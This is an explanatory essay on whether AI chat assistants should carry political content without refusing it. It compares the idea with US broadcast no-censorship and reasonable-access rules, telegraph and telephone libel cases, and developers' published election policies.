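# Should AI assistants be required to carry political content they cannot refuse?

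## What a duty to carry would mean for an AI assistant

An AI assistant is a general-purpose chat product built on a large language model, a program that learns patterns from vast amounts of text and writes new text in reply to a user's request. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known examples. The developer, the company that trains the model and sets the rules for its use, decides which requests the assistant will decline. A refusal can be total or partial. In a partial refusal, the assistant gives a weaker or more hedged version of what the user wanted.

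Under section 315 of the US Communications Act, a broadcast station that gives airtime to a candidate may not alter or reject the candidate's broadcast because of its content. In return for following this no-censorship rule, the station gets a liability shield, which means nobody can successfully sue it for what the candidate said. Lawyers call any legal duty to transmit another person's message "forced carriage". The question is whether a similar duty makes sense for AI assistants.

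Suppose a candidate for the US Senate records a spot, in her own voice, accusing her rival of trading a vote for a contractor's donations. The station that sells her the time has to broadcast the spot as she recorded it, even if its managers think the accusation is false. The rival can sue the candidate over a false accusation, but not the station. Now suppose an aide on the same campaign asks an AI assistant to draft such a spot, and supplies only the rival's name and the gist of the accusation. The assistant has to write the whole script, which includes choosing whether to say the donations "bought" the vote or merely preceded it, and whether to include the rival's denial.

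A rule against altering the candidate's message cannot apply when the assistant acts as an aide, because no message exists until the model writes one. So anyone who proposes a duty for assistants has to specify what the assistant must do. Debate on the subject tends to treat five different duties as one.

### Five duties

| Duty | In broadcasting or telephony | For an AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
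| Carry a third party's message unaltered | A station airs the candidate's spot without cutting the accusation | A chat product that sells advertising runs a campaign's advertisement exactly as the campaign supplied it |
| Give rivals equal opportunities | A station that lets one candidate use its airtime offers the rival comparable use | An assistant that drafts an attack for one campaign drafts an equally good one for the other |
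| Serve all customers | A telephone company installs a line for any party's headquarters on the same terms | A developer opens an account for any campaign, whatever its politics |
| Fulfil every lawful request | A telephone company puts a call through whatever the caller intends to talk about | The assistant writes the attack spot even if the developer's own policies forbid it |
| Keep its own answers neutral | Until 1987 the "fairness doctrine" required stations to air contrasting views on controversial issues | When a user asks which candidate has the better health plan, the answer favours neither |

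Unaltered carriage is the duty closest to the no-censorship rule, but it has little to do with what a language model does. It would apply most clearly to advertising that a company sells alongside the chat, because those words belong to someone else. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, prohibits all political advertisements on its platform, according to its *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026). A lawmaker who wanted to copy the broadcasting rule faithfully would start with advertising and could leave the model alone.

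Under the equal opportunities rule, a station owes a candidate nothing until it has let a rival on the air. Applied to AI assistants, the rule could require a developer that writes an attack spot for one candidate to write one for a rival, but a developer that declines to write them for anybody would comply fully.

The main legal duty of a common carrier, such as a telephone company, is to serve all customers on equal terms. For a telephone company, this is nearly the same as a duty to fulfil every lawful request, since connecting one call is much like connecting another. An AI assistant, however, can serve every customer and still refuse some lawful requests. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* sets out limits on campaign messaging that apply to every user, not only to official campaigns. Both parties' committees can open accounts, but the same tasks are off limits to both. This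 arrangement largely satisfies a duty to serve all customers but clearly fails a non-refusal mandate, which would require an assistant to fulfil lawful requests whatever the developer's policies are.

That definition makes the duty depend on what is lawful. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that more than half of US states have passed laws that ban deceptive AI-generated campaign media or require a disclaimer on it. Federal courts have blocked the laws of Hawaii and California. If the aide asked for a fake recording of the rival accepting the money, whether the assistant had to make it would depend on the state and perhaps on when the aide asked.

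### Where two of the duties collide

A non-refusal mandate can conflict with a neutrality mandate, which is a rule that an assistant's own answers must not favour one political viewpoint. Both appeal to people who suspect developers of political bias. If an aide asks for a speech arguing that a rival is unfit for office, a non-refusal mandate requires the assistant to write it as one-sidedly as the aide wants. A strict neutrality mandate that applied to every text the model produced would prohibit that speech, as well as one for the other side.

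A legislature could soften the conflict in two ways. It could treat the speech as the user's and apply the neutrality rule only to what the assistant offers unprompted or in answer to a plain question. That works for a speech under the candidate's name, but less well for a user who asks for "the case against" a politician and only reads the result. Alternatively, it could define neutrality by how the assistant treats matched requests, so that the assistant could write as harshly as a user likes about one side provided it would write as harshly about the other.

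Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) address the same problem in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*. They score models on pairs of prompts about opposing political subjects, measuring whether tone and framing stay symmetrical across the pair and whether the answers give real help. A model that hedges everything scores well on symmetry but badly on help, while one that adopts whatever slant each prompt invites does the reverse. When they rewarded a small model for both qualities, both scores rose, so an assistant need not, in general, choose between evasion and slant. However, they count uncritical adoption of the user's framing as a fault, and the aide who wants an attack speech is asking for exactly that. Their result therefore eases the conflict more for people seeking analysis than for people ordering advocacy.

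### Where refusals come from

A law against refusals would also have to account for the four layers of an assistant at which they arise. A developer can change some of these layers far more easily than others.

The deepest layer is training, the process that fixes the model's numerical settings before the public uses it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, and the model is adjusted to make highly rated kinds of answer more likely. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) presented the company's first public description of desired model behaviour, partly as a guide for the people doing this work. Anthropic, which makes Claude, uses a related method called character training, in which it writes down traits and rewards answers that fit them. One trait, published in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), commits the model to avoiding rhetoric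 that could unduly change people's political views or serve in political advertisements. A refusal that comes from training is a tendency spread through the whole model, so there is no line of text that a regulator could order the company to delete.

The system prompt does consist of such lines. They are instructions that the developer places ahead of every conversation and can rewrite without retraining the model. Anthropic also puts its rules on political even-handedness there. It concedes that the method is not foolproof, but finds that the prompt can make a substantial difference to the answers. The prompt on Claude.ai, the company's consumer product, does not apply to businesses that build their own products on the model through its application programming interface (API). They may configure Claude to reflect their own values, within the usage policy. A firm selling software to one political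 party could therefore offer an openly partisan assistant that runs on the same model as the even-handed one.

This affects who would owe the duty. Curl and Rozenshtein treat model developers, the businesses that deploy applications, and end users as separate targets for regulation, and a refusal in the partisan product might come from either the developer or the deploying business.

Filters are separate programs that scan a request or an answer and flag or block it. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes automated classifiers of this kind, along with a team that investigates coordinated abuse. Developers can also alter an output instead of withholding it. When a user asks ChatGPT for an image of election interference, or for one that may discourage voting, OpenAI now returns a cartoon-like illustration instead of a photorealistic picture. A broadcast station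 that changed a candidate's material this way because of its content would breach the no-censorship rule. For an image generator, the change is a partial refusal, which many people would think sensible. It is also a safety refusal, meaning a refusal that the developer intends as a way to prevent harm.

The last layer is the usage policy, the contract terms that users accept. The developer enforces it against accounts, often after the model has done what the user asked. Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), people who break the rules may lose access, and they can appeal. This layer can differ widely from the others. Before the 2024 US election, OpenAI did not allow people to build applications for political campaigning, but the Mozilla Foundation used an ordinary ChatGPT subscription to produce personalised campaign advertisements for different kinds of voter in about five minutes. A model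 can also decline something that the policy permits. If a non-refusal mandate covered only the model's replies, a developer could let the model write the aide's attack spot and then close the campaign's account for requesting it.

### What developers' rules now provide for political requests

OpenAI's usage policies, effective November 20, 2026, prohibit political campaigning, lobbying, election interference and "demobilization" (discouraging people from voting). The company's help page narrows the ban on campaigning, which would otherwise seem to cover the aide's request. It defines political campaigning as generating or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Campaigns may use the tools for research, internal memos and planning, and to draft speeches, scripts or talking points that a person will deliver. They may not use them to produce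 campaign emails, texts, robocalls or social media posts, to tailor messages to segments of the electorate even when a human reviews each one, or to run a chatbot that talks to voters. OpenAI says these limits are meant to give the public and governments more time to adapt to AI.

OpenAI's rule depends on how a message is delivered and hardly at all on its content. ChatGPT may help write an accusation that a candidate will speak at a rally, but it may not turn the same accusation into forty emails for forty kinds of voter. A broadcast spot is harder to classify because it is a script that a person will deliver, which OpenAI allows, but also an advertisement that may reach a million households. The published examples do not settle whether ChatGPT may help write one.

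OpenAI's Model Spec, which the company revised on October 29, 2026, describes how the model should behave inside those limits. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need judgment for situations their instructions do not address, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI sets the boundaries, businesses that build on the model direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within both. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that the model should be objective by default on contested questions but can take a side when a user asks it to. She adds that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully reflect the document.

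The Spec generally favors doing what the user wants. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compares the new text with the old and takes OpenAI's position to be that the model should warn people when they are making a mistake and then let them make it. Firm limits remain, and he finds the underlying hierarchy essentially unchanged. OpenAI has thus voluntarily adopted a mild form of two of the five duties: the model should answer neutrally unless the user wants otherwise, and comply unless a boundary forbids it. A statute would remove the company's power to decide where the boundaries lie.

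Anthropic's published instructions for Claude focus on even-handedness. Claude should avoid volunteering political opinions, keep to the facts, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. It should also make the best case for most viewpoints when a user asks, in terms that people who hold the view would recognise as their own. This means writing one-sided arguments on request, so Anthropic, like OpenAI, treats neutrality as a default rather than a requirement for every text. By saying "most", Anthropic keeps some discretion over which viewpoints qualify.

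Anthropic's usage policy looks more permissive than OpenAI's on campaign work. It forbids deceptive political campaigns, fake content meant to influence political discourse, voter fraud and misleading information about how to vote. In its tests of how its models handle election requests, Anthropic lists "creating campaign content" among the legitimate requests that Claude should fulfil. That seems to conflict with the trait about political advertisements that the company published five months earlier. Anthropic revises its traits regularly and may have dropped or reinterpreted that one. If it has not, the usage policy allows the aide's request for an attack ad but the training discourages it, and the aide could not tell from the policy alone whether Claude would write the ad.

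Requests like the aide's make up a small part of what people ask. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations from a single week. About 5.75% of US conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% concerned elections or voting. Requests that broke the election rules came to about 0.002%, or at most about five conversations in a sample of that size. This figure counts violations, not refusals, and covers only one company's consumer product, so it cannot show how often assistants refuse lawful political work.

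Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that the political share had risen to about 10% by Election Day. Most people asking about politics wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. On judicial races and ballot measures, however, they were much more likely to ask for help weighing the options or deciding how to vote. A voter who asks for that kind of help has no message for anyone to carry, and neutrality is the duty, of the five, that bears most directly on the answer.

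## How American broadcasters came to carry candidates' speech uncensored

In 1927, Congress forbade radio stations to censor candidates but did not protect the stations from lawsuits over what the candidates said. For the next 32 years, no broadcaster could be sure who would pay if a candidate committed libel (publishing a false statement that damages someone's reputation) in a speech the law seemed to forbid the station to cut. In 1959, judges shielded stations from liability by a single vote. A legislature that copied this arrangement for AI assistants would be combining the censorship ban with a liability shield that Congress had once considered and dropped.

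### A duty without a shield

Section 18 of the Radio Act of 1927, the first comprehensive federal law on radio, introduced both the equal opportunities rule and the no-censorship rule. An earlier draft would have treated a station that admitted any candidate as a common carrier, as Justice Hugo Black recounted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Farmers Union v. WDAY* (1959). Senator Clarence Dill, who managed the bill, proposed expressly protecting stations from civil and criminal liability for anything a candidate said uncensored, and the Senate agreed. The committee that reconciled the Senate and House texts removed this immunity without explanation.

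The omission soon caused trouble in Nebraska. On August 11, 1930, the evening before the state's primary, the Lincoln station KFAB broadcast a speech by Richard Wood, a candidate for railway commissioner. Senator George Norris had already used the station, so KFAB had given time to his Republican challenger, W. M. Stebbins, who chose Wood to speak for him. Wood used part of the speech to attack C. A. Sorensen, the state's attorney general, who was seeking re-election. He called Sorensen "an irreligious libertine, a mad man and a fool" and accused him of using court injunctions to protect gambling houses in Omaha.

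Sorensen sued Wood and the station, KFAB, for $100,000. A jury awarded him one dollar from Wood and nothing from KFAB. The station had argued that it did not know beforehand what Wood would say, that the law barred it from censoring him, and that it was a common carrier in any case. In *Sorensen v. Wood* (1932), the Nebraska Supreme Court rejected these defences and ordered a new trial. It read the ban on censorship as covering only the "political and partisan trend" of a speech, so a station could still cut a libel. A station that failed to do so was liable, as a newspaper would be, however careful it had been. KFAB had equipment that could have silenced Wood instantly, but its announcer, who was present, paid no attention to the speech.

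The judges also pointed out that broadcasters had been insisting at their own annual meetings that they were not common carriers. This made the common-carrier defence awkward for KFAB, which wanted a carrier's protection without the duty to serve everyone.

Sorensen won a judgment the second time and the parties then settled, so the station's appeal to the U.S. Supreme Court ended without a ruling. The trade magazine Broadcasting (1932) reported that many other stations were enforcing rigid rules on political broadcasts during that year's campaign because they feared sharing a speaker's liability. Congress carried section 18 over into the Communications Act of 1934 as section 315, again without discussing who would pay. Broadcasters lobbied for either the power to cut libels or express immunity from liability for them. Members of Congress introduced bills for both, but none passed.

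### Port Huron

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the agency that licenses stations, rejected Nebraska's reading in 1948. A station in Port Huron, Michigan, had arranged to broadcast talks by several candidates in a city election. Its managers read one of the scripts, thought it libellous and refused to air it. They then refused to carry any broadcasts in that campaign, according to the National Association of Broadcasters (NAB, 1948). The FCC ruled that the station had censored the candidate by refusing a speech because of its content, and that the ban on censorship contained no exception for libel.

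The FCC added that federal law had displaced state libel law, so a station would not owe damages for a libel it was forbidden to cut. This was only an opinion offered in passing, since nobody had sued the station for libel. Just two of the five commissioners who took part expressly endorsed it, and by 1958 the FCC was less sure, advising stations that they "might be absolved". Station managers in those years therefore could not tell whether airing a libel would bring a ruinous lawsuit, even though they knew that cutting it could endanger the licence.

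### Townley's speech

WDAY, a radio and television station in Fargo, North Dakota, was in that position in October 1956. Two candidates for the US Senate, Milton Young and Quentin Burdick, had used its studios to record and broadcast speeches. A third candidate, A. C. Townley, asked for the same opportunity and submitted a script. In it he claimed that both opponents took orders from the Farmers Union, and that its leaders' programme would "establish a Communist Farmers Union Soviet right here in North Dakota".

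According to the North Dakota Supreme Court's *Farmers Educational & Cooperative Union of America v. WDAY, Inc* (1958), the station then told Townley that it believed some of his statements were false, that they were libellous if so, and that it would air the speech only if he demanded it under section 315. He did, and WDAY broadcast the speech on October 29. The Farmers Union sued Townley and the station for a total of $100,000. WDAY conceded that the words were libellous on their face, so the courts had to decide only whether the station was liable for them.

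A North Dakota statute protected broadcasters from liability for other people's words, but the trial judge held that it violated the state constitution. WDAY did not contest that ruling and relied on section 315 alone. The trial judge dismissed the claim against the station, and the state's supreme court agreed by four votes to one. It reasoned that a law requiring a station to broadcast a speech must also protect the station from liability for it, and that the Farmers Union could sue the man who wrote and delivered the speech.

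Judge Morris, who dissented, was willing to protect a station when one candidate defamed another, because candidates expose their reputations by running, but he objected to protecting it when a candidate defamed an "innocent bystander" such as the Farmers Union. He argued that letting the victim sue the speaker was not enough, because the damage from a libel comes from its spread, and the station had spread this one. The U.S. Supreme Court majority never directly answered that argument.

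### Two questions before the Supreme Court

The U.S. Supreme Court first ruled, unanimously, that a station could not cut libellous passages from a candidate's speech. Writing for the Court, Black saw no sign that Congress had used "censorship" in a narrower sense than the ordinary one. He also thought that a power to cut libels would be unworkable. Whether a statement is libellous depends on defences such as truth and fair comment, which judges find difficult even with months to consider them, and a station would have to decide in the middle of a campaign. A nervous station would remove anything faintly objectionable, and a partisan one could use libel as a pretext for weakening a candidate it disliked. In either case, no court could reverse the cuts before the election.

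The Court divided five to four on the second question, whether a state could still make the station pay damages. Black called it "unconscionable" to punish a station for conduct the statute required. The Farmers Union had suggested that stations could buy insurance. Black replied that the Court could not know whether insurers would sell it, or at what price, and that stations could not easily pass on the cost, because section 315 barred them from charging candidates more than other customers. The Farmers Union had also suggested that a worried station could refuse all candidates. Black considered this the worst outcome, since the law was meant to get political debate on the air.

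The bill's history was the weak part of Justice Black's argument, and he admitted that some of it favoured the Farmers Union, since Congress had deleted an express immunity for stations. But Congress had also declined to let stations protect themselves by censoring candidates, and it had amended section 315 without correcting the FCC's view, which it knew about.

Justice Felix Frankfurter, joined by Justices Harlan, Whittaker and Stewart, agreed that WDAY had no right to cut the speech, but objected to the Court granting an immunity that Congress had removed in 1927 and repeatedly failed to restore. He argued that federal law displaces state law when Congress says so or when the two truly contradict each other. A station could obey section 315 by airing the speech and state law by paying damages afterwards, which would make political broadcasts less profitable but not impossible.

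Frankfurter also doubted that stations faced much danger. No state court had held a station liable after finding that it could not censor, and about forty states had passed laws giving broadcasters at least partial protection. He did not think it would be absurd for North Dakota to impose liability, since neither the station nor the Farmers Union could have prevented the harm, and a state might reasonably decide that the station should bear the loss.

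The dissent's account of what Congress had done is hard to fault, but the majority had the stronger argument about how stations would behave. Broadcasters had tightened their rules after *Sorensen*, and the Port Huron station had stopped airing candidates for an entire campaign because of one script. If stations must carry candidates' speech uncensored only when they choose to give candidates airtime, they have a reason to give them none, and the risk of damages makes that reason stronger.

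The decision released only the station from liability. The Farmers Union could still pursue its claim against Townley, who had admitted making the broadcast but denied that it was libellous. The value of such a claim depends on what the speaker can pay, and Townley did not even have a lawyer present when the state courts heard the case. Still, the arrangement left the injured party with someone to sue, because a person other than the carrier had chosen the words.

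### Who counts as a candidate, and what counts as a use

Section 315 protects a "legally qualified candidate". According to the FCC's *Revisions to Political Programming and Record-Keeping Rules* (2022), this is someone who has publicly announced a candidacy, is eligible for the office, and either has a place on the ballot or is seeking write-in votes. A write-in candidate must also show evidence of a real campaign, such as speeches, leaflets, press releases or a headquarters, which may be the candidate's home. Since 2022 stations have also been able to count a campaign website and social media activity.

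The protection begins when the candidate makes a "use" of the station. The FCC defines this as a positive, identifiable appearance of the candidate's voice or likeness that lasts at least four seconds and falls outside the exempt kinds of news programme. Opponents then have one week to ask for equal opportunities. The Senate candidate who accused her rival in her own voice made a use, so the station cannot censor the recording. If a narrator had read the same script and the candidate was neither seen nor heard, the station could censor it. Wood's 1930 speech on KFAB would probably count as his own use under this test, because he was a candidate and listeners heard his voice, even though the time belonged to Stebbins.

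A candidate's appearance can count as a use even if it is not a campaign message. In its *Codification of the Commission's Political Programming Policies* (1991), the FCC tried to limit the term to appearances that the candidate had controlled, sponsored or approved after entering the race. Under that definition, a station could have shown Ronald Reagan's old films during his campaigns without owing his opponents equal opportunities. The present definition does not depend on the candidate's approval, so when a station shows a film featuring an actor who is running for office, the actor's opponents can again claim equal opportunities.

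News programmes are the main exception. In September 1959, less than three months after the WDAY decision, Congress exempted newscasts, news interviews, news documentaries in which the candidate's appearance is incidental to the subject, and on-the-spot coverage of news events. Each must be "bona fide", which for a newscast the FCC has interpreted to mean that the programme reports current events much as a traditional newscast does, and that the station is not airing it to promote a candidacy. Appearances on these programmes are not "uses", so they don't entitle opponents to time or protect candidates from editing, even if a news editor cuts an hour's interview to one embarrassing sentence.

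The following year Congress went further and suspended the equal opportunities requirement for presidential and vice-presidential nominees, but only for the 1960 election, according to the notes to the U.S. Code's *Candidates for public office*. Stations could then broadcast the debates between John F. Kennedy and Richard Nixon without offering comparable time to every minor candidate.

### Closing the door to everyone

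Section 315 has never itself required a station to let any candidate use its facilities, and the FCC's *Equal opportunities* (2010) repeats this provision in the agency's rules. A station could therefore turn every candidate away, but it had to decide to do so in advance. The Port Huron managers turned candidates away after reading a script they disliked, and the FCC treated that as censorship.

Until 1972, little prevented a station from staying out of politics. The FCC regarded political broadcasting as part of a station's duty to serve the public and could consider it when deciding whether to renew the station's licence. But no individual candidate could demand time unless an opponent had already received some.

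Congress then added section 312(a)(7), the rule of reasonable access. It lets the FCC revoke a station's licence for "willful or repeated failure" to give or sell reasonable amounts of time to a legally qualified candidate for federal office. The same law added the words "under this subsection" to the escape clause of section 315, which made clear that the clause did not cancel the new duty.

The first major test came in October 1979, when President Jimmy Carter's campaign asked the three big television networks to sell it half an hour of evening time in early December. Carter planned to announce then that he was running again. CBS offered five minutes late one evening and another five in the daytime. NBC replied that December was too early for political programmes, and ABC said it had not decided when to begin selling time for the 1980 campaign. The FCC ruled four to three that all three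 networks had broken the law.

The U.S. Supreme Court upheld that finding in *CBS v. FCC* (1981), by six votes to three. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that Congress had given individual federal candidates a right they could enforce promptly once a campaign had begun. Stations could consider how much time a candidate had already bought, how badly a broadcast would disrupt their schedules, and how many opponents were likely to claim equal opportunities. But they had to judge each request on its merits and explain a refusal. CBS's policy of offering every presidential candidate the same five-minute segments was unreasonable because it ignored what each candidate had asked for, which in Carter's case was half an hour to set out his record.

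The networks also argued that the rule violated their own freedom of speech under the First Amendment. Burger answered that a broadcasting licence grants exclusive use of a scarce public resource and can therefore carry public obligations. In *Red Lion*, a 1969 decision on the fairness doctrine, the Court had put the rights of viewers and listeners before those of the broadcaster, and Burger applied the same principle. He also stressed that only federal candidates could invoke the rule, and only to advance their own candidacies, and that the Court had never approved a general right of access to the media. An AI developer holds no such licence, so this reasoning would not automatically justify a similar duty on assistants.

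Stations must now provide time to federal candidates, including in prime time, at least during the 45 days before a primary and the 60 days before a general election. They may keep candidates' advertisements out of news programmes. Congress has since exempted noncommercial educational stations from the duty to provide time. Candidates for governor, mayor or the state legislature have no right of access, because Congress considered including them but confined the rule to federal races. A station can still refuse every candidate for city commissioner if it decides early enough.

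An AI developer would find a duty modelled on reasonable access much harder to satisfy than one modelled on section 315 alone. OpenAI's uniform limits on campaign messaging would probably breach the reasonable access duty because, like CBS's policy, they apply regardless of a particular campaign's needs.

### Racist and graphic advertisements

Together, the two rules mean that a commercial station often has to sell time to a federal candidate and then air whatever the candidate brings. J. B. Stoner's 1972 campaign for the US Senate in Georgia, within months of the new law, showed how far this obligation went. Stoner called himself the candidate of white people, and his broadcast advertisements attacked Black people in openly racist terms. The NAACP and the Anti-Defamation League asked the FCC to stop the broadcasts, which they said were offensive and meant to incite violence.

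The FCC refused. It saw no adequate evidence that the advertisements created an immediate danger of violence, and it worried that if a threat of unrest were enough to take a candidate off the air, a candidate's enemies could silence him by making one. The stations had to keep carrying a message that many of their managers presumably found repellent.

Twenty years later, stations tried a milder response to another Georgia candidate. In July 1992 Daniel Becker, who was running for the House of Representatives, ran an advertisement on WAGA-TV that included photographs of aborted fetuses. It aired at 7:58 p.m., and many viewers complained. In October Becker asked to air a half-hour programme about abortion on a Sunday afternoon, after a professional football game, but the station offered him only the hours between midnight and 6 a.m. In 1994 the FCC allowed stations to move such material to later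 hours. It had found that the July advertisement was not indecent but that graphic images of this sort could harm children, and it reasoned that moving a broadcast to a later hour was not censorship if the station aired it in full.

The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit disagreed in *Becker v. Federal Communications Commission* (1996). Judge James Buckley wrote that a candidate who risks losing his audience will be tempted to soften his message, and that this pressure is itself a form of censorship. The station also could not easily separate the images from Becker's political message, because he wanted people to see what he opposed. Late scheduling also meant breaking one of the other two rules. It denied Becker equal opportunities if his opponent stayed in prime time, and it denied the opponent reasonable access if the station moved him to a late slot too.

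Buckley drew on two earlier FCC rulings that show how broadly the agency had come to define censorship. In one, the radio station WPAM agreed to air a candidate's spot unchanged but warned the committee paying for it that a lawsuit might follow. The candidate rewrote the text, and the FCC held that the warning amounted to censorship. In the other, the FCC held that a station may not make a candidate promise to cover the station's losses from a lawsuit, because the demand might discourage the candidate from speaking. Stations therefore cannot use contracts to get the protection they lacked before 1959. If a legislature applied this definition to AI assistants, it would cover partial refusals and discouraging warnings as well as outright refusals.

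Some legal limits seem to survive, though their scope is uncertain. A federal criminal statute prohibits obscene, indecent or profane broadcasts, and the D.C. Circuit confined its ruling to advertisements that were not indecent. The FCC said in Port Huron, in a passage the North Dakota Supreme Court quoted, that a station might still be able to block statements that broke the Communications Act or another federal law. The FCC's answer in the Stoner case suggests that a real and immediate danger of violence might also justify a refusal. A station may ask to see an advertisement in advance to check that it names its sponsor, and may add the name if it is missing.

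Falsehood is not on that list, and state law offers a station little help. The WDAY decision concerned only libel, but a state that tried to punish a station for airing a candidate's own AI-generated fake would face much the same objection, that federal law had left the station no choice.

### Advertisements by outside groups

Now suppose a group of the Senate candidate's supporters, not the candidate herself, wants to broadcast the claim that her rival sold his vote. The group is not a candidate, so it has no right to reasonable access. The FCC also noted in 1991 that, under the Communications Act, stations are not common carriers and have no duty to accept any particular person or group. The station can reject the advertisement, ask for changes, or demand evidence first.

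Because the station is free to refuse the advertisement, it has no immunity if the advertisement is defamatory. The majority in *WDAY* protected stations from paying damages for broadcasts the law compelled them to carry, and no law compels this one. The station is in roughly the position of KFAB in 1930, except that since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a politician who sues over a false statement has to prove that the publisher knew it was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. The rival's lawyers can make that easier to prove by sending the station evidence against the claim, which gives the station good reason to drop the advertisement.

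An outside group's advertisement can also create obligations that the station did not expect. If it shows a candidate favourably for four seconds or more, the appearance may count as a use even though she never asked for it, and her opponents could then claim time of their own. An attack advertisement that shows only her rival does not have that effect, because a use has to be a positive appearance.

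A station may therefore have to air a candidate's own ad even if it is convinced that an accusation in the ad is false. If it airs the same accusation in an ad from her supporters, it may have to pay damages.

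## What other carriage rules required, and who was liable

American telegraph companies had some protection from libel suits more than half a century before the *WDAY* decision gave it to broadcasters. Judges developed it for a similar reason: the companies had a legal duty to send other people's messages. The duty to serve is much older than the protection. For centuries, carriers had to accept everyone's goods and pay for any they lost.

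### Ferrymen and innkeepers

In 1348 an English royal court held a ferryman liable for the death of a mare he had undertaken to carry safely across the river, because he had overloaded his boat. Under the usual rules the court had no reason to hear the case, since the owner had no contract under seal and the ferryman had used no force. But the court decided that a man who takes on a task and does it badly has committed a wrong.

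Ray's *Off the Rails* (2024) traces common carriage back to that ruling. Courts came to hold that anyone who "held out" a service to the public, by offering it generally as a business, had promised to perform it with care. Innkeepers and common carriers also had to serve everyone who applied. When an innkeeper in 1835 defended turning away a guest who had arrived after midnight, the judge replied that travellers most needed a room late at night.

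These businesses also faced heavier liability than others. They had to pay for a customer's lost property even without proof that they had been careless, because a traveller far from home could hardly prove that the innkeeper had robbed him.

Ray finds a separate origin for the duties of utilities. Utilities used powers that only a government can grant, such as a legal monopoly or eminent domain (the power to take private land for public use), and in return they owed service to everyone. Ray puts telegraph companies in this group because they ran their wires over land they did not own. The distinction affected liability in an 1866 New York case, in which a customer telegraphed an order for $700 of gold and a transmission error changed it to $7,000. A carrier of goods would have been liable without proof of fault, but the court thought it close to absurd to apply that rule to a business that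 carried only words. Telegraph companies kept the duty to serve but escaped the strict liability that carriers of goods faced.

An AI developer fits neither history well, because it doesn't move passengers or goods and doesn't need eminent domain to reach its users. Ray rejects common carrier status for social media platforms on similar grounds. A legislature that imposed a duty to serve on AI assistants would be creating a new obligation, whatever name it used.

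### A telegram about a candidate

In 1936 Thomas O'Brien was the Union Party's candidate for both vice-president and US senator from Massachusetts. On September 30 someone handed a clerk at a Western Union office in Boston a 1,461-word telegram attacking O'Brien's character. It bore the name Robert Robinson and was addressed to Father Charles Coughlin, who had advised O'Brien to run. An operator sent it within an hour. O'Brien sued Western Union for libel and lost before a jury. He lost again on appeal to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit, in *O'Brien v. Western Union Telegraph Co.* (1940).

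No statute expressly told telegraph companies to accept defamatory messages. Judge Magruder inferred a duty from the Communications Act, which forbids common carriers to discriminate unreasonably among customers. He reasoned that a company needed enough protection from liability to handle messages quickly. Western Union's Boston offices had handled 72,626 messages on the day at issue in the case.

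A clerk who checked each telegram for libel would have had to judge both whether the words were damaging and whether the sender had a "privilege", a legally recognised reason for passing on a damaging claim, as when someone reports a suspected crime. Courts disagreed about whether a citizen who honestly believed harmful claims about a candidate had a privilege to repeat them, and Magruder thought it preposterous to expect a telegraph clerk to know the answer. Cautious clerks would also send doubtful telegrams up a chain of managers, so more people inside the company might read the libel than if the clerk had just transmitted it.

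Western Union could still be liable if the employee who sent a message knew that it was spurious, or that the sender was acting in bad faith to injure someone. Magruder expected such cases to be rare. Ten years later, in *Western Union Telegraph Co. v. Lesesne* (1950), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit stated a slightly stricter test, under which a company was liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that the message was not privileged.

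An earlier federal case, *Nye v. Western Union Tel* (1900), concerned telegrams alleging that a Minneapolis lawyer had sold his political support in the 1896 election. The judge agreed that a telegraph company could not act as a censor, but he thought it had both a right and a duty to refuse a message that was "clearly libelous" on its face and obviously meant only to defame. He compared this to a passenger carrier's right to exclude a person with a contagious disease. He thought the telegrams about the lawyer did not meet the test for refusal, because a clerk might have supposed that a friend was warning the lawyer about a rumour.

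### A recorded message in Buffalo

Telephone companies gained broader protection because no employee handles the words of a call. Judge Gabrielli set out the facts of the main New York case, *Anderson v. New York Tel. Co.* (New York Court of Appeals, 1974). In 1969 Donald Jackson, who had a weekly radio programme in Buffalo, urged his listeners to call two telephone numbers. Callers heard a recording that accused Leroy Anderson, a bishop with 65 churches, of fathering children by women and girls in his church. Jackson had leased the recording equipment from the telephone company.

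Anderson obtained a letter from the county's social services department saying it had no record of him as a father in such a case. He took it to the company, where a manager listened to the recording and said he would try to persuade Jackson to stop. Jackson then added new accusations. Anderson sued the company, which by then knew what its equipment was playing.

Anderson lost. Gabrielli reasoned that the company had not published the recording at all. If someone types a libel on a leased typewriter, the firm that leased it out isn't liable, even if it knows about the libel, and a telephone company has less freedom than that firm to take its equipment back. The court as a whole in *Anderson v. New York Telephone Co.* adopted the opinion of Witmer, who had dissented when a lower court ruled for Anderson. Witmer also concluded that the company was not a publisher, and added that even if it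 were, it would be liable only if it knew or had reason to know that Jackson had no privilege, which in this case meant that Jackson was lying or did not care whether the claims were true. Anderson's denial and his letter did not establish that, and two of his own ministers had believed the accusations.

Witmer imagined party workers telephoning voters with a message criticising an official, and the official complaining to the telephone company that parts of it were false. If a complaint could make the company liable, it would have to listen to the calls, investigate, and cut off the party's service when it had doubts. If the company turned out to be wrong, damages would reach the party too late to help in the election. Justice Black had made nearly the same point about broadcasters in *WDAY*.

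A telephone company's duty to serve has limits. Reid (2024), in *Uncommon Carriage*, reports that courts widely let telephone companies disconnect lines used for illegal gambling, and that a federal statute requires them to do so once a law enforcement agency gives notice. The company does not have to decide for itself how its customers are using their lines. A non-refusal mandate for AI assistants could include a similar exception, but official notice would usually come after the assistant had already answered.

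### What the label leaves open

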